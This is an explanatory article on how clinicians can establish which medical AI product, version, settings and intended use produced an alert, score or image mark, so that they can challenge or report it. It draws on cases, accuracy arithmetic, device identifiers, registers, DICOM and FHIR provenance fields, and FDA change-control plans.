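# How clinicians can identify and challenge a medical AI system: identity, version and intended use

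## What contesting an AI output means, and what a clinician must know first

Contesting an AI output in medicine means objecting, with reasons, to something an AI system has shown a clinician about a patient, in a way that lets somebody answer. The output may be an alert, a risk score, a mark on a scan, a draft note or a recommendation. Doctors and nurses have long questioned test results and one another's opinions. With an AI output, they often start with less information, because they may not know which product produced it, which version was running, or what the developer built it to do.

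Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case from a few years ago at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

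The published account doesn't name the product, developer or version. *Incident 1374* in the AI Incident Database describes the alert only as "purportedly" AI-generated. Hart didn't need these details to be right about the fluids, but he would have had much less evidence if he had wanted to argue that the flag itself was wrong. The woman's catheter did not rule out sepsis, and the flag may well have been correct.

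Alerts and risk scores like this one appear in the electronic health record. In the imaging viewer, a system may mark a suspected lesion or move a chest CT up the worklist because of a possible clot in the lung. Dictation tools, including "ambient scribes" that listen to a consultation, draft notes. Chatbots answer typed questions, sometimes about the patient's own records, as Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR does. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) argue that these uses carry very different risks and need different levels of evidence. Not every alert comes from AI. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* defines an alert as a software message that may be based on a fixed rule, an order, an entry in the record or a predictive model. A clinician may not be able to tell which from the screen.

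### Ignoring, overriding, challenging, reporting

Ignoring an output means taking no action on it and recording no judgement about it. This requires no knowledge of the patient or the system. Anyone who reads the record later cannot tell whether a clinician considered the output and dismissed it or never read it.

Overriding an output means deciding not to follow it, with or without stating a reason. The clinician must know the patient and have the authority to decide, which nurses do not always have. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm did not account for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved the override.

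Clinicians sometimes override an alert for reasons other than disagreement. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that urged primary care physicians to treat high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert used fixed rules, not an AI model, and physicians had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. It fired 1,243 times. Physicians overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%) by choosing "remind me next visit", which needed no justification. The most common reason for overriding it was a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement, and some physicians overrode it with the comment "done". A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that clinicians think a system is wrong. Override rates for AI systems in primary care are also hard to find. None of the eleven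 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overrode it.

Overriding the system is not a safe default either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, saw the AI system's diagnosis, and could then change their own. Of the 499 cases where they initially disagreed with the system, they were correct in 379 of the 395 where they accepted its diagnosis and 33 of the 104 where they still disagreed. The study tested one accurate system on still images, so it cannot establish how overrides turn out on a ward, where the clinician can examine the patient, but it is evidence against treating refusal as the cautious option.

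A challenge is a reasoned objection that a clinician makes to someone, or records somewhere, so that it can be answered. It needs a reason that another person can check, such as a wrong input, a missing fact, or a patient unlike those in the validation study. Typing the objection back into a chatbot is not a challenge in this sense. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of ten language models in which asking only "Are you sure?" lowered diagnostic accuracy, because the models changed more correct answers than incorrect ones. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, but it does not require anyone to answer them. According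 to the European Parliament, the high-risk duties do not start until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

A clinician who reports a fault is making a claim about the system, with the patient's case as evidence, so a report needs the most technical detail. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose that it include the product and version, the intended use, the clinical setting, the state of the input data, the output, and what the user did next. Nobody has yet tested their template prospectively. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* also recommends that hospitals log errors and near misses with the product version. Hart overrode what the alert had triggered and challenged it aloud. It is unclear whether there was a fault to report, since a correct sepsis alert can still lead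 to the wrong treatment.

### Contestability, for patients and for clinicians

What information does an effective objection need? Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, worked this out for patients. They start from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions, and observe that a bare right to say "I disagree" is empty. A patient can contest a diagnosis effectively only with information of four kinds, which they break down into thirteen items:

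- **Use of data:** what types of personal data the system used, and where they came from.
- **Bias:** what data the developer trained the system on, who labelled those data, and what tests for bias the system has had.
- **Performance:** how accurate the system is, how testers established that, which indicators drove this diagnosis, what the alternatives were, and what would lead to a reconsideration.
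- **Division of labour:** what the AI system did, what the health professionals did, and who bears responsibility.

Ploug and Holm present this as a modest demand. Hospitals can meet it without giving up accurate but opaque models, because it does not require anyone to be able to retrace the model's calculation. That seems right for most of the list, but it is less convincing for the indicators behind a particular diagnosis and for the alternatives. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm themselves write that most current explanation methods describe how a system works in general, and that systems often do not explain why they discarded other possibilities. They also argue that such explanations rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting. Explanations are a weak safeguard for clinicians as well. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians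 in which deliberately biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting as a layperson's demand that someone revoke a decision already made. A clinician, by contrast, usually sees the output before anyone has made a decision, and can examine the patient again or check whether the system used the right blood result. Because the clinician and the system divide the work, a patient's complaint may also be about the clinician's own reliance on the system.

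*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR* explains that the legal right to contest belongs to the patient, as the data subject. A clinician relies instead on professional standing and whatever authority the hospital grants. Health professionals surveyed in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* asked whether they would have the authority to challenge an AI system and how they would recognise a problem with one. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that human oversight is meaningful only if clinicians have enough information and opportunity to intervene.

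The thirteen items also omit the product's name, version and intended use. This hardly matters for a patient, because Ploug and Holm make developers and hospitals responsible for producing the information, and these can find out what they sold or bought. But the patient often asks the clinician, who has to find the right document before answering any of the thirteen questions.

### Identity, then version, then intended use

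A clinician needs to identify the system first because the later checks depend on it. The product name, developer and identifier together pick out one system, and without them the clinician can't tell which document to consult. The clinician also needs the version, meaning the exact release and the settings in force, because a document for another version may describe what is in effect a different product. The intended use is the developer's statement of what the system is for, which patients it is for, who should use it and in what setting. Without that statement, the clinician can't tell whether the system's performance figures apply to the patient.

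To challenge an alert effectively, a clinician needs to know which model and version produced it. If the alert came from the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of health records, the clinician can find an external validation at a large academic centre, summarised by Abdelqader and colleagues. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that it ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results are strong grounds for challenging an alert from that version. But Scientific American reports that Epic has since released a second version, which the company says performs better, and the old figures do not measure that version's performance.

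A clinician can sometimes reject an output on clinical evidence alone, without knowing which system produced it. In the trial by Samal and colleagues, one physician overrode a recommendation with the comment "angioedema to ACE!" because the patient had previously had dangerous swelling in reaction to ACE inhibitors. The physician needed no label or validation study to justify the override. But bedside evidence cannot stop the same recommendation from reaching the next such patient. To prevent that, somebody has to trace the system. It need not be the clinician, provided that the hospital can identify the product from the patient and the time of the recommendation.

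The version can also be irrelevant. UC Davis Health tried out BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, and told nurses that it could help to detect haemorrhagic stroke early. Beebe objected that those signs change late in a stroke, and that the sensor did not measure earlier ones such as slurred speech. Her objection applied to any software release that used the same signals. The hospital later dropped the device, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Many updates may also leave a model's accuracy unchanged. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, but the figure does not show how many of the updates changed what the devices detect. A clinician still needs to know that an update happened to judge whether it was harmless.

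A mismatch with the intended use removes a reason to trust an output, but it does not prove the output false. A model validated only in adults may still be right about a particular sixteen-year-old. Beebe's objection to the sepsis alert was strong if the model used the white cell count, which leukaemia disturbs, but only documentation for that product could have settled whether it did.

The little evidence available suggests that most disagreements are not as plain as the drug reaction, and that the chain is therefore not a luxury. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a user study in nephrology and obstetrics, found that clinicians challenged the system hardest in grey areas and where missing a sign would have serious consequences. Lack of time is a serious obstacle to using the chain. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and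 future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about computer-read electrocardiograms, clinicians said that emergencies leave no time to reason about an output, and one wanted "to know less". In an emergency, the clinician acts first and follows the chain later to build an argument, which is possible only if there is a record of where the output came from.

### The accuracy measures, in 1,000 patients

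A challenge to an AI output depends largely on performance figures, three of which come up repeatedly. In a hypothetical example, a system screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. With a higher threshold, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more patients.

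Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With prevalence written as *p*, it equals

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

On a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 who do not have it. Its positive predictive value drops to about 7%. This is the main arithmetical reason to ask which patients a developer's figures describe.

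Bedside staff mostly see a system's alerts, which are the top row of the table. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, a positive predictive value near 50%. Patients whom a system misses trigger no alert, so nurses can learn little about its sensitivity from the alerts they see.

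The same arithmetic helps a clinician decide when false alerts warrant a fault report. In the table, 70% of alerts are false even though the system performs exactly as its developer stated, so one false alarm justifies an override but is almost no evidence of a fault. If the alerts concern unrelated patients, three in a row will be false about 34% of the time (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70), and ten in a row about 3% of the time. A run of ten would be worth reporting, but the clinician can judge this only with the developer's stated figures for the same product and version, in similar patients.

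## Finding out which system produced the output

To look up those figures, a clinician must first identify the product. The search starts at the screen and moves outwards:

1. Establish whether an AI system was involved at all.
2. Look for the product and developer on the screen, or behind a link, an information icon or an "About" menu.
3. Ask the people who keep the hospital's AI inventory, or the informatics or patient safety team.
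4. Look the name up in a public register, to confirm who the developer is and to reach the official documents.

Before starting these steps, the clinician should note the patient, the time, the screen and the exact wording of the output. If step 2 doesn't turn up a name, an informatics team will need these details to search the system's logs, which may contain a name that the screen didn't show.

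### Whether AI was involved

Asking the informatics team is often the quickest way to find out whether a fixed rule or a predictive model produced the alert. If it was a rule, the clinician can ask to see it and check it line by line.

Some record systems can mark AI content automatically. HL7, which publishes the main standards for exchanging health records, has defined a code, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), that software can attach to any entry AI produced or altered. The code does not show how much of the entry came from AI or whether a clinician reviewed it. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, HL7's guide to using the code in its current health record standard (FHIR), requires the mark on every AI-influenced entry. But this requirement applies only to systems that follow the guide, and an earlier build from HL7 left marking optional, so in most hospitals a missing mark is no evidence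 that a person wrote the entry.

An algorithm's name on a scan does not prove that AI was involved. IHE (2022), an initiative that sets out how manufacturers should apply existing standards, covers both classical image processing and machine learning in its *AI Results* profile. If nobody can tell whether AI was involved, the clinician can still go on to the next step, because the search for a name is the same for any software.

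### The name on the screen

Ideally, the system's name appears next to its result. *AI Results*, by Lin and Holler, describes an imaging viewer from their own company, Visage Imaging, that can show the algorithm's name and version number beside the scan, with a notice that the result is a diagnostic aid. A radiologist can then tell that an algorithm, rather than a colleague, made a measurement. The text is highly customisable, so two hospitals with the same viewer may show different amounts of it.

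Other viewers don't show the system's name by default. The IHE profile requires a viewer to "make available for display" the identifier, version, name and manufacturer of the algorithm behind each result, so a viewer that hides these details behind a menu still complies. If a clinician can't find them in the menus, the administrator of the hospital's image archive (PACS) can open the file and read the fields directly.

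The name on the screen may also belong to the wrong product. Many radiology departments receive AI results through a platform, a hosted service that can run algorithms from several companies. In the draft second edition of *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the Royal College of Radiologists asks every platform to send a declaration with its results, listing the abnormalities the algorithms looked for and the sensitivity and specificity for each. The list does not include the algorithm's identity, which the College only encourages suppliers to provide as coded data. A radiologist could therefore receive accuracy figures for an unidentified algorithm and have no way to check them.

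### The unique device identifier

A clinician who finds an "About" screen should copy the unique device identifier (UDI), a code that regulators require on most medical devices. The UDI's first part, the device identifier (UDI-DI), identifies one model from one manufacturer and is the lookup key in official databases. The second part, the production identifier, describes the particular item, and for software it normally contains the version number.

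Software often has no box or casing to carry a unique device identifier (UDI), so US rules require stand-alone software that counts as a medical device to show this code in plain text, either at start-up or through a menu command such as "About". The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires the code to appear on a readily accessible screen. Software without a user interface must be able to transmit the code to other software. In the United States, anyone can enter the code's device identifier in AccessGUDID, a free public database, to look up the product and company.

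The UDI may not help a clinician at the bedside identify the algorithm. The "About" screen of a viewer or record system identifies that software, but the algorithm that produced a mark or score may be a separate product with its own UDI. The UDI is also often missing from the result. Medoco Health's *Orthovision AI FHIR Implementation Guide*, which specifies how one AI product writes to health records, requires the model's display name but makes the UDI optional. Software that no regulator treats as a medical device usually has no UDI.

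### Asking the hospital

A hospital's AI inventory should let clinicians identify a product and its supplier from a vague description, such as "the thing that estimates bone age". NHS Lothian's *Freedom of Information* (2026), the Edinburgh health board's reply to a public request, includes an inventory in the form of a spreadsheet that lists each product's supplier, purpose, service area, type of AI, medical device class and stage of use. A clinician who doubted a bone-age estimate could learn from it that the product was BoneXpert, from Visiana.

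The spreadsheet also has no column for the version or the UDI. The board reported 37 deployed systems in its letter, but the spreadsheet marks ten entries as abandoned and only six as fully operational, and two of those six manage vehicles and the board's carbon footprint. The board answered "unknown" to questions about when it first deployed each system and how the system had been validated on local patients. It is safer to search by supplier and purpose as well as name, because two entries called "Childhood Asthma Management" come from different suppliers, and one entry spells the product "Painchek" and its supplier "Paincheck".

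A hospital may also keep the information under another heading. When asked whether it had a register of AI algorithms, East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust pointed to a general register of its systems that flags any with an AI element. A clinician who asked there for "the AI inventory" might be told that none existed. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that hospitals publish a record for each consequential clinical AI system, naming the system, vendor, intended purpose and accountable owner. That would help, and the most useful addition for a clinician would probably be the label that staff see on the screen, listed next to the product's real name.

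Recent surveys show only indirectly how many clinicians and hospitals know which AI tools they use. HealthLeaders' *Physician AI adoption surges* reports that 81% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, with an average of 2.3 uses each. These figures omit any tool that a physician does not recognise as AI, such as an unlabelled score in the patient record.

In a survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical information software, 29% of healthcare providers were aware of their organisation's main AI policies, compared with only 17% of administrators, who were three times as likely to be actively involved in developing such policies. BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents to the same survey had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work without using it, and a further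 17% had used one. One in ten had used one for direct patient care. An inventory of approved products would not help to trace the output of these tools.

A separate survey, reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, found that 51% of clinicians who knew of any AI policy at their organisation knew that it listed approved and unapproved tools. The share among all clinicians must be lower, because the 51% excludes those who knew of no policy. None of these surveys tested whether clinicians could name the system behind a particular output.

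National governments may know no more than hospitals do. In *Accident and Emergency Departments* (Ahmed, 2026), a written answer to the UK Parliament, a health minister conceded that the government did not know how many AI triage or patient-flow tools emergency departments had. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Add your Trust's information to our registry* invites NHS hospitals to list the AI systems they use. The registry can suggest which products a department has, but participation is voluntary, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a product is not in use.

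If the informatics team cannot name the system either, the clinician can still object on clinical grounds. The clinician should also report the missing name as a problem in itself, because without it the hospital could not trace a fault in that system or act on a recall.

### Matching the name to a public register

In the United States, clinicians can look first at the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) list of AI-enabled devices authorised for sale. Each entry links to the FDA's device database, which often holds a public summary of the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), published in June, reported about 1,450 devices on the list, and the technology vendor IntuitionLabs reported 1,614 after the September update.

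A match confirms that the product exists and who makes it, but the absence of a match proves little. The FDA warns that its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is "not a comprehensive resource". The agency finds devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications, so it can miss a device whose summary doesn't include them. The list also lags behind decisions. The newest decision in the update of 4 September 2026 dated from 29 June, and Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, noted an earlier gap between updates from September 2024 to July 2025, although the underlying information was in the FDA's searchable databases throughout. A clinician who finds nothing on the list should therefore search the device database by company and product name.

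That search may return several entries for one product. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023), in *The clinician-AI interface*, searched the database for AI that helps clinicians interpret medical images, using the three-letter product codes that the FDA gives to each type of device. They found 140 clearances for 104 products. They counted a clearance as a new version of an existing product if its name, manufacturer, intended use and disease matched those of an earlier clearance. A clinician can use the same test, and should note the submission number because a later clearance may describe a different release.

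The EU's database, EUDAMED, became much more useful in 2026. Four of its six modules, covering companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, became compulsory on 28 May, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025) from the Austrian regulator, BASG. Only authorities use the market surveillance module. *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, from the Irish regulator, HPRA, gives a later registration deadline of 28 November 2026 for devices that were already on the market. A device that a company keeps selling in the EU after that date should therefore have an entry.

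An older product may still be missing from EUDAMED. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that a company need not register a device if it had no units left to sell from 28 May 2026 onwards, unless a later safety action requires an entry. A hospital can keep using such software for years. Obelis' *What Happens on 28 November 2026?* (2026) adds that devices approved under the EU's earlier rules do not use the same grouping codes as newer ones, so a search by manufacturer may work when a search by code fails. EUDAMED does not cover Great Britain, where the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, keeps a separate public register.

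Many tools that clinicians use are not in any device register. The Congressional Research Service reports that US law does not treat software as a medical device if it is for hospital administration, general wellness, electronic patient records, or the storage or display of certain data. The law also excludes clinical decision support that meets specific criteria, including that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A risk score inside the record system may be excluded, and so may a tool that drafts or summarises notes. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. General-purpose chatbots and models that a hospital built for its own use are also usually missing from device registers.

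A tool's function does not always show whether it counts as a medical device. NHS Lothian's inventory lists two AI scribes for primary and community care. It records Heidi's as a Class I medical device and the class of Augnito's as unknown. Seven other entries are labelled "research use only", including tools that predict deterioration in children with asthma. For products like these, the only remaining sources of information are the hospital's own records and the supplier.

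### Identity that travels with the output

A clinician would need to do far less of this searching if every output included data identifying the system that produced it. Two standards make that possible. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, stores information about each image or result in numbered fields. The DICOM (2026) template for identifying an algorithm requires the name and version, while the manufacturer and parameters (the settings) are optional. DICOM (2024) sets the same requirements for the equivalent fields in other kinds of DICOM file.

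FHIR, the health-record standard, splits the information between linked entries. A "Device" entry describes the AI system. A "Provenance" entry connects that device to the result it produced, and can also name the person who checked the result and the data that went into it. The result itself, such as an "Observation", carries the AIAST code. This is how the main fields would look for an invented product that measures lung nodules on CT scans:

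| Information | DICOM field | FHIR field | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | Manufacturer's Model Name (0008,1090) | Device.deviceName | LungExample |
| Developer | Manufacturer (0008,0070) | Device.manufacturer | Example Imaging Ltd |
| Version | Software Versions (0018,1020) | Device.version | 3.2.1 |
| Settings | Algorithm Parameters (0066,0032) | None in HL7's outline | Minimum nodule size 5 mm |
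| Mark of AI involvement | None in the IHE list | meta.security | AIAST |

IHE also asks for a "Device UID" in the DICOM file. This identifier works like a serial number for one copy of the software. It is not the regulator's UDI, despite the similar name, so entering it in a public register will return nothing.

If the FHIR fields are filled in, an informatics team can trace a result to the device with a single query. For observation 1234, the query is `Provenance?target=Observation/1234&reason=AIAST`. HL7 warns against reading too much into an empty response, because Provenance is optional in its guide. The entry may carry the AIAST code, which shows that AI was involved, without identifying the system.

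Nobody seems to have measured how often these fields are filled in when they reach hospitals, but many appear to arrive empty. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Integrating Imaging Tools Helps Radiology AI Deliver Real Value*, Kent Hutson, who co-chairs IHE's radiology planning committee, says that many AI companies are new to medicine and either don't know the standards or have little experience with them. As a result, many products enter the market without supporting the standards. Radiology Today's *Imaging Informatics* reports that some vendors still deliver results as PDFs or as "secondary capture", which is in effect a screenshot. A screenshot may show a product name, but software cannot search for it reliably. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers structured formats, but its draft still accepts secondary capture for marks on images.

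FHIR identification is at an earlier stage. The ballot version of HL7's guide carried a notice that no official version existed yet, and the later text is a working build that changes regularly. For now, these fields may be a shortcut, but clinicians should expect to need the inventory as well.

### When the name is missing or misleading

A record system might show a column headed "Deterioration risk", with a number for each patient but no product name. Searching a public register for that heading is likely to fail, because the hospital may have written it. The clinician can ask the informatics team which model or rule fills the column and who supplied it. Even if the score came from the supplier of the record system, the clinician needs the score's own name, because a record system can contain several models.

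Clinicians can rarely trace an unnamed mark on a scan to a single product from what the tool does. McNamara and colleagues found 14 cleared products for bleeding inside the skull, all of them triage tools that flag urgent scans, in a count that ended in October 2023. An archive administrator can still compare a list of candidates with the hospital's contracts, but the clinician should not quote any one product's figures until someone has confirmed the match.

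Several models can contribute to one result, and the clinician may be objecting to only one of them. In IHE's example, a lung-screening algorithm reports an overall risk category, supported by the position, size and density of each nodule. If the algorithm has marked a blood vessel as a nodule, the error is in detection, but if the nodules are right and the category is wrong, the error is in scoring. IHE requires the system that creates the result to list every algorithm that contributed to it, in a set of fields called the "Contributing Equipment Sequence". The general equipment fields in the same file describe only the system that created the file. That system may be a gateway that packages results for other companies' software, so anyone who reads only those fields may blame the wrong product.

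Chains of AI components are harder to record in FHIR. In its earlier build, HL7 suggested listing automated checks on an AI output as additional devices in the Provenance entry. For workflows in which several AI agents call one another, HL7 said the process was complex to capture and suggested attaching a process diagram, but had not yet provided an example. Until hospitals have a better way to record chains, a clinician who suspects one should ask the supplier to list the components in order. If nobody can separate them, the clinician should address the challenge to the combined product.

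When a hospital built the model itself, there may be no outside documentation. The clinician needs the name of the team that maintains the model now, which may not be the team that built it. On a scan, DICOM's optional field for an algorithm's source is worth checking because it can hold the name of a researcher or university.

When a tool is resold or embedded in other software, the name the clinician sees may be clear but belong to another company. NHS Lothian's inventory lists an AI assistant from DentalWings that segments dental scans inside coDiagnostiX, Straumann's software for planning implants. A dentist would probably know the tool as coDiagnostiX. A register may list such a tool under the original developer, the company that sells it, or both. The UDI or the legal manufacturer's name on the label is a better search term than the brand. If neither is available, the clinician can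 ask the seller whose algorithm it is.

Text pasted into a note is probably the hardest output to trace. The AIAST code belongs to the entry that the AI system wrote, and copying the text into another entry does not necessarily copy the code. Text from a chatbot outside the record system never had a code. Pasting chatbot text into notes may well be common. *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a Black Book Market Research survey of 136 front-line staff, in which 58% had used a generic AI tool such as ChatGPT for work in the past month. Common uses included patient letters and summaries of clinical information.

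The person who signed a note is usually the only reliable source on where pasted text in it came from. A colleague who used an unauthorised tool may hesitate to admit it, so it helps to ask where a particular statement came from before asking about AI. If the colleague cannot say, the clinician should check the statement against the original results and letters, and correct the note if these do not support the statement.

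## Establishing the version and settings in use

A clinician who knows the product's name still has to find out which version produced the output. The "About" screen shows the current version, which may not be the one that produced an alert last week. It also usually gives only the software's release number, and a developer or hospital can change how a system behaves without changing that number.

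### What a version number may leave out

An AI system has several layers, and different people control them:

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | Would a clinician notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release | The program that gathers the inputs, runs the model and displays the result | The developer; the hospital may choose when to install it | Often, if the screen looks different |
| Trained model | The values, learned from data, that turn inputs into a score or mark | The developer, or the hospital if it built the model | Rarely, unless the outputs shift a lot |
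| Threshold | The score above which the system raises an alert | The developer, or the hospital if the product allows it | Perhaps, from more or fewer alerts |
| Local configuration | The wards, patients and data fields the system covers, and who receives its alerts | The hospital's informatics team, sometimes with the supplier | Seldom, unless alerts stop or reach new people |
| Prompt | The standing instructions that a product sends to a language model with each request | The developer, and sometimes the hospital | Rarely, though the style or layout may change |
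| Foundation model | A large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build products | The company that runs the model | Hardly ever |

Developers largely decide which changes get a new version number, and the number may stay the same when a hospital changes its own settings.

Local configuration is easy to overlook. If a laboratory starts to report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, under a new code and nobody updates the link to a deterioration model, the model may treat the result as missing and substitute a typical value. Patients with failing kidneys would then get risk scores that are too low, even though the release, model and threshold had not changed. A clinician who blamed the developer's latest update would be mistaken, and only the hospital's informatics team could fix the link.

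Products that use language models have more parts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds three: the retrieval strategy (how the product selects documents to give the model), the guardrails (which block certain requests or answers) and the orchestration logic (which determines the next step).

Because the system has so many layers, asking the informatics team when each one was last changed is more useful than asking which version is in use. If every change came before the output in question, the current settings produced it. If a layer was changed afterwards, the clinician needs that layer's earlier setting.

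### The same alert under two releases

A system's results can depend heavily on which release is in use. In an invented example, a system screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition. Release A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%, so it correctly flags 80 of the 100 patients with the condition and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 without it. Release B has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 60 of the 100 with the condition and 45 of the 900 without it.

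| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 260 | 105 |
| Flagged patients who have the condition | 80 (31%) | 60 (57%) |
| Patients left unflagged | 740 | 895 |
| Unflagged patients who have the condition | 20 (2.7%) | 40 (4.5%) |

Most alerts are false under Release A and true under Release B, but the absence of an alert is less reassuring under Release B. Release B gives 135 fewer patients a false alarm and misses 20 more who are ill, so whether it is better depends on how much harm a missed case does.

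Clinicians can apply the same figures to a patient at higher or lower risk than average by working in odds. An alert multiplies the odds of the condition by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 4 for Release A and 12 for Release B. If there is no alert, the odds are multiplied by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which is 0.25 for A and about 0.42 for B. For example, if a doctor gave a patient a 30% chance of having the condition before looking at the screen, an alert would raise that to about 63% under Release A and 84% under Release B. Without an alert, it would fall to about 10% under A and 15% under B. This assumes that both releases are as accurate in these patients as in others, and that the doctor's estimate is not based on the same facts as the system's score.

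The version also affects whether a run of false alerts points to a fault. Five false alerts in a row, in unrelated patients, will happen about 16% of the time under Release A and about 1.4% of the time under Release B, so such a run would be fairly good evidence of a fault only under Release B.

The two releases could contain the same model and differ only in their threshold, in which case a hospital could turn one into the other by editing a single setting. Staff would probably notice that alerts had fallen by 60%, and might well welcome it. They would be much less likely to notice the 20 extra missed patients, because nothing on the screen would draw attention to them.

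### Updates that the FDA has agreed in advance

In the United States, the FDA must normally authorise a significant change to an authorised device before the developer makes it. However, a developer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can later make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the plan's three parts: the changes the developer intends to make, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan might let a developer retrain a model on images from new scanners, provided that sensitivity on a fixed test set stays at or above 75%. An update that turned Release A into Release B would fall below that threshold, so the developer could not introduce it under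 the plan.

The FDA issued its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and again on 18 August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). The guidance covers AI-enabled software in general. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the draft's title referred only to machine learning.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the label tell users that the device has an authorised change control plan and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how people should use it. After an update, the developer should revise the label to describe the change and the device's current performance. Developers should also explain how they will inform users of changes, for instance through a version history.

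A clinician who suspects a recent update should ask for the version history before searching the FDA's database. An update made under a predetermined change control plan needs no new submission, so the database entry may still describe the device as the FDA first authorised it. The version history is useful only if it reaches the people who read the alerts. A developer can notify a hospital's IT department and reasonably consider its users informed, even if those people hear nothing. These plans exist only for medical devices, so many risk scores and note-writing tools have none.

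### Products built on another company's model

Suppose a company sells a tool that drafts discharge summaries by sending the patient's notes to a foundation model that a second company runs on its own servers. The first company controls the prompt and the interface, but the second decides when to change the model, and may do so while the tool's version number stays the same.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that a company building a tool on another developer's model may also be unable to see how that developer trained, tested or updates the model. The supplier may therefore be unable to tell a hospital what changed.

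Some model companies offer dated names so that customers can request the same release every time. These names are useful, but they may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o evaluated other AI agents. In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18 on the study's measure of "coupling". In June, the researchers repeated the experiment with the same protocol and dated model name, and all eight runs gave exactly zero. They concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation.

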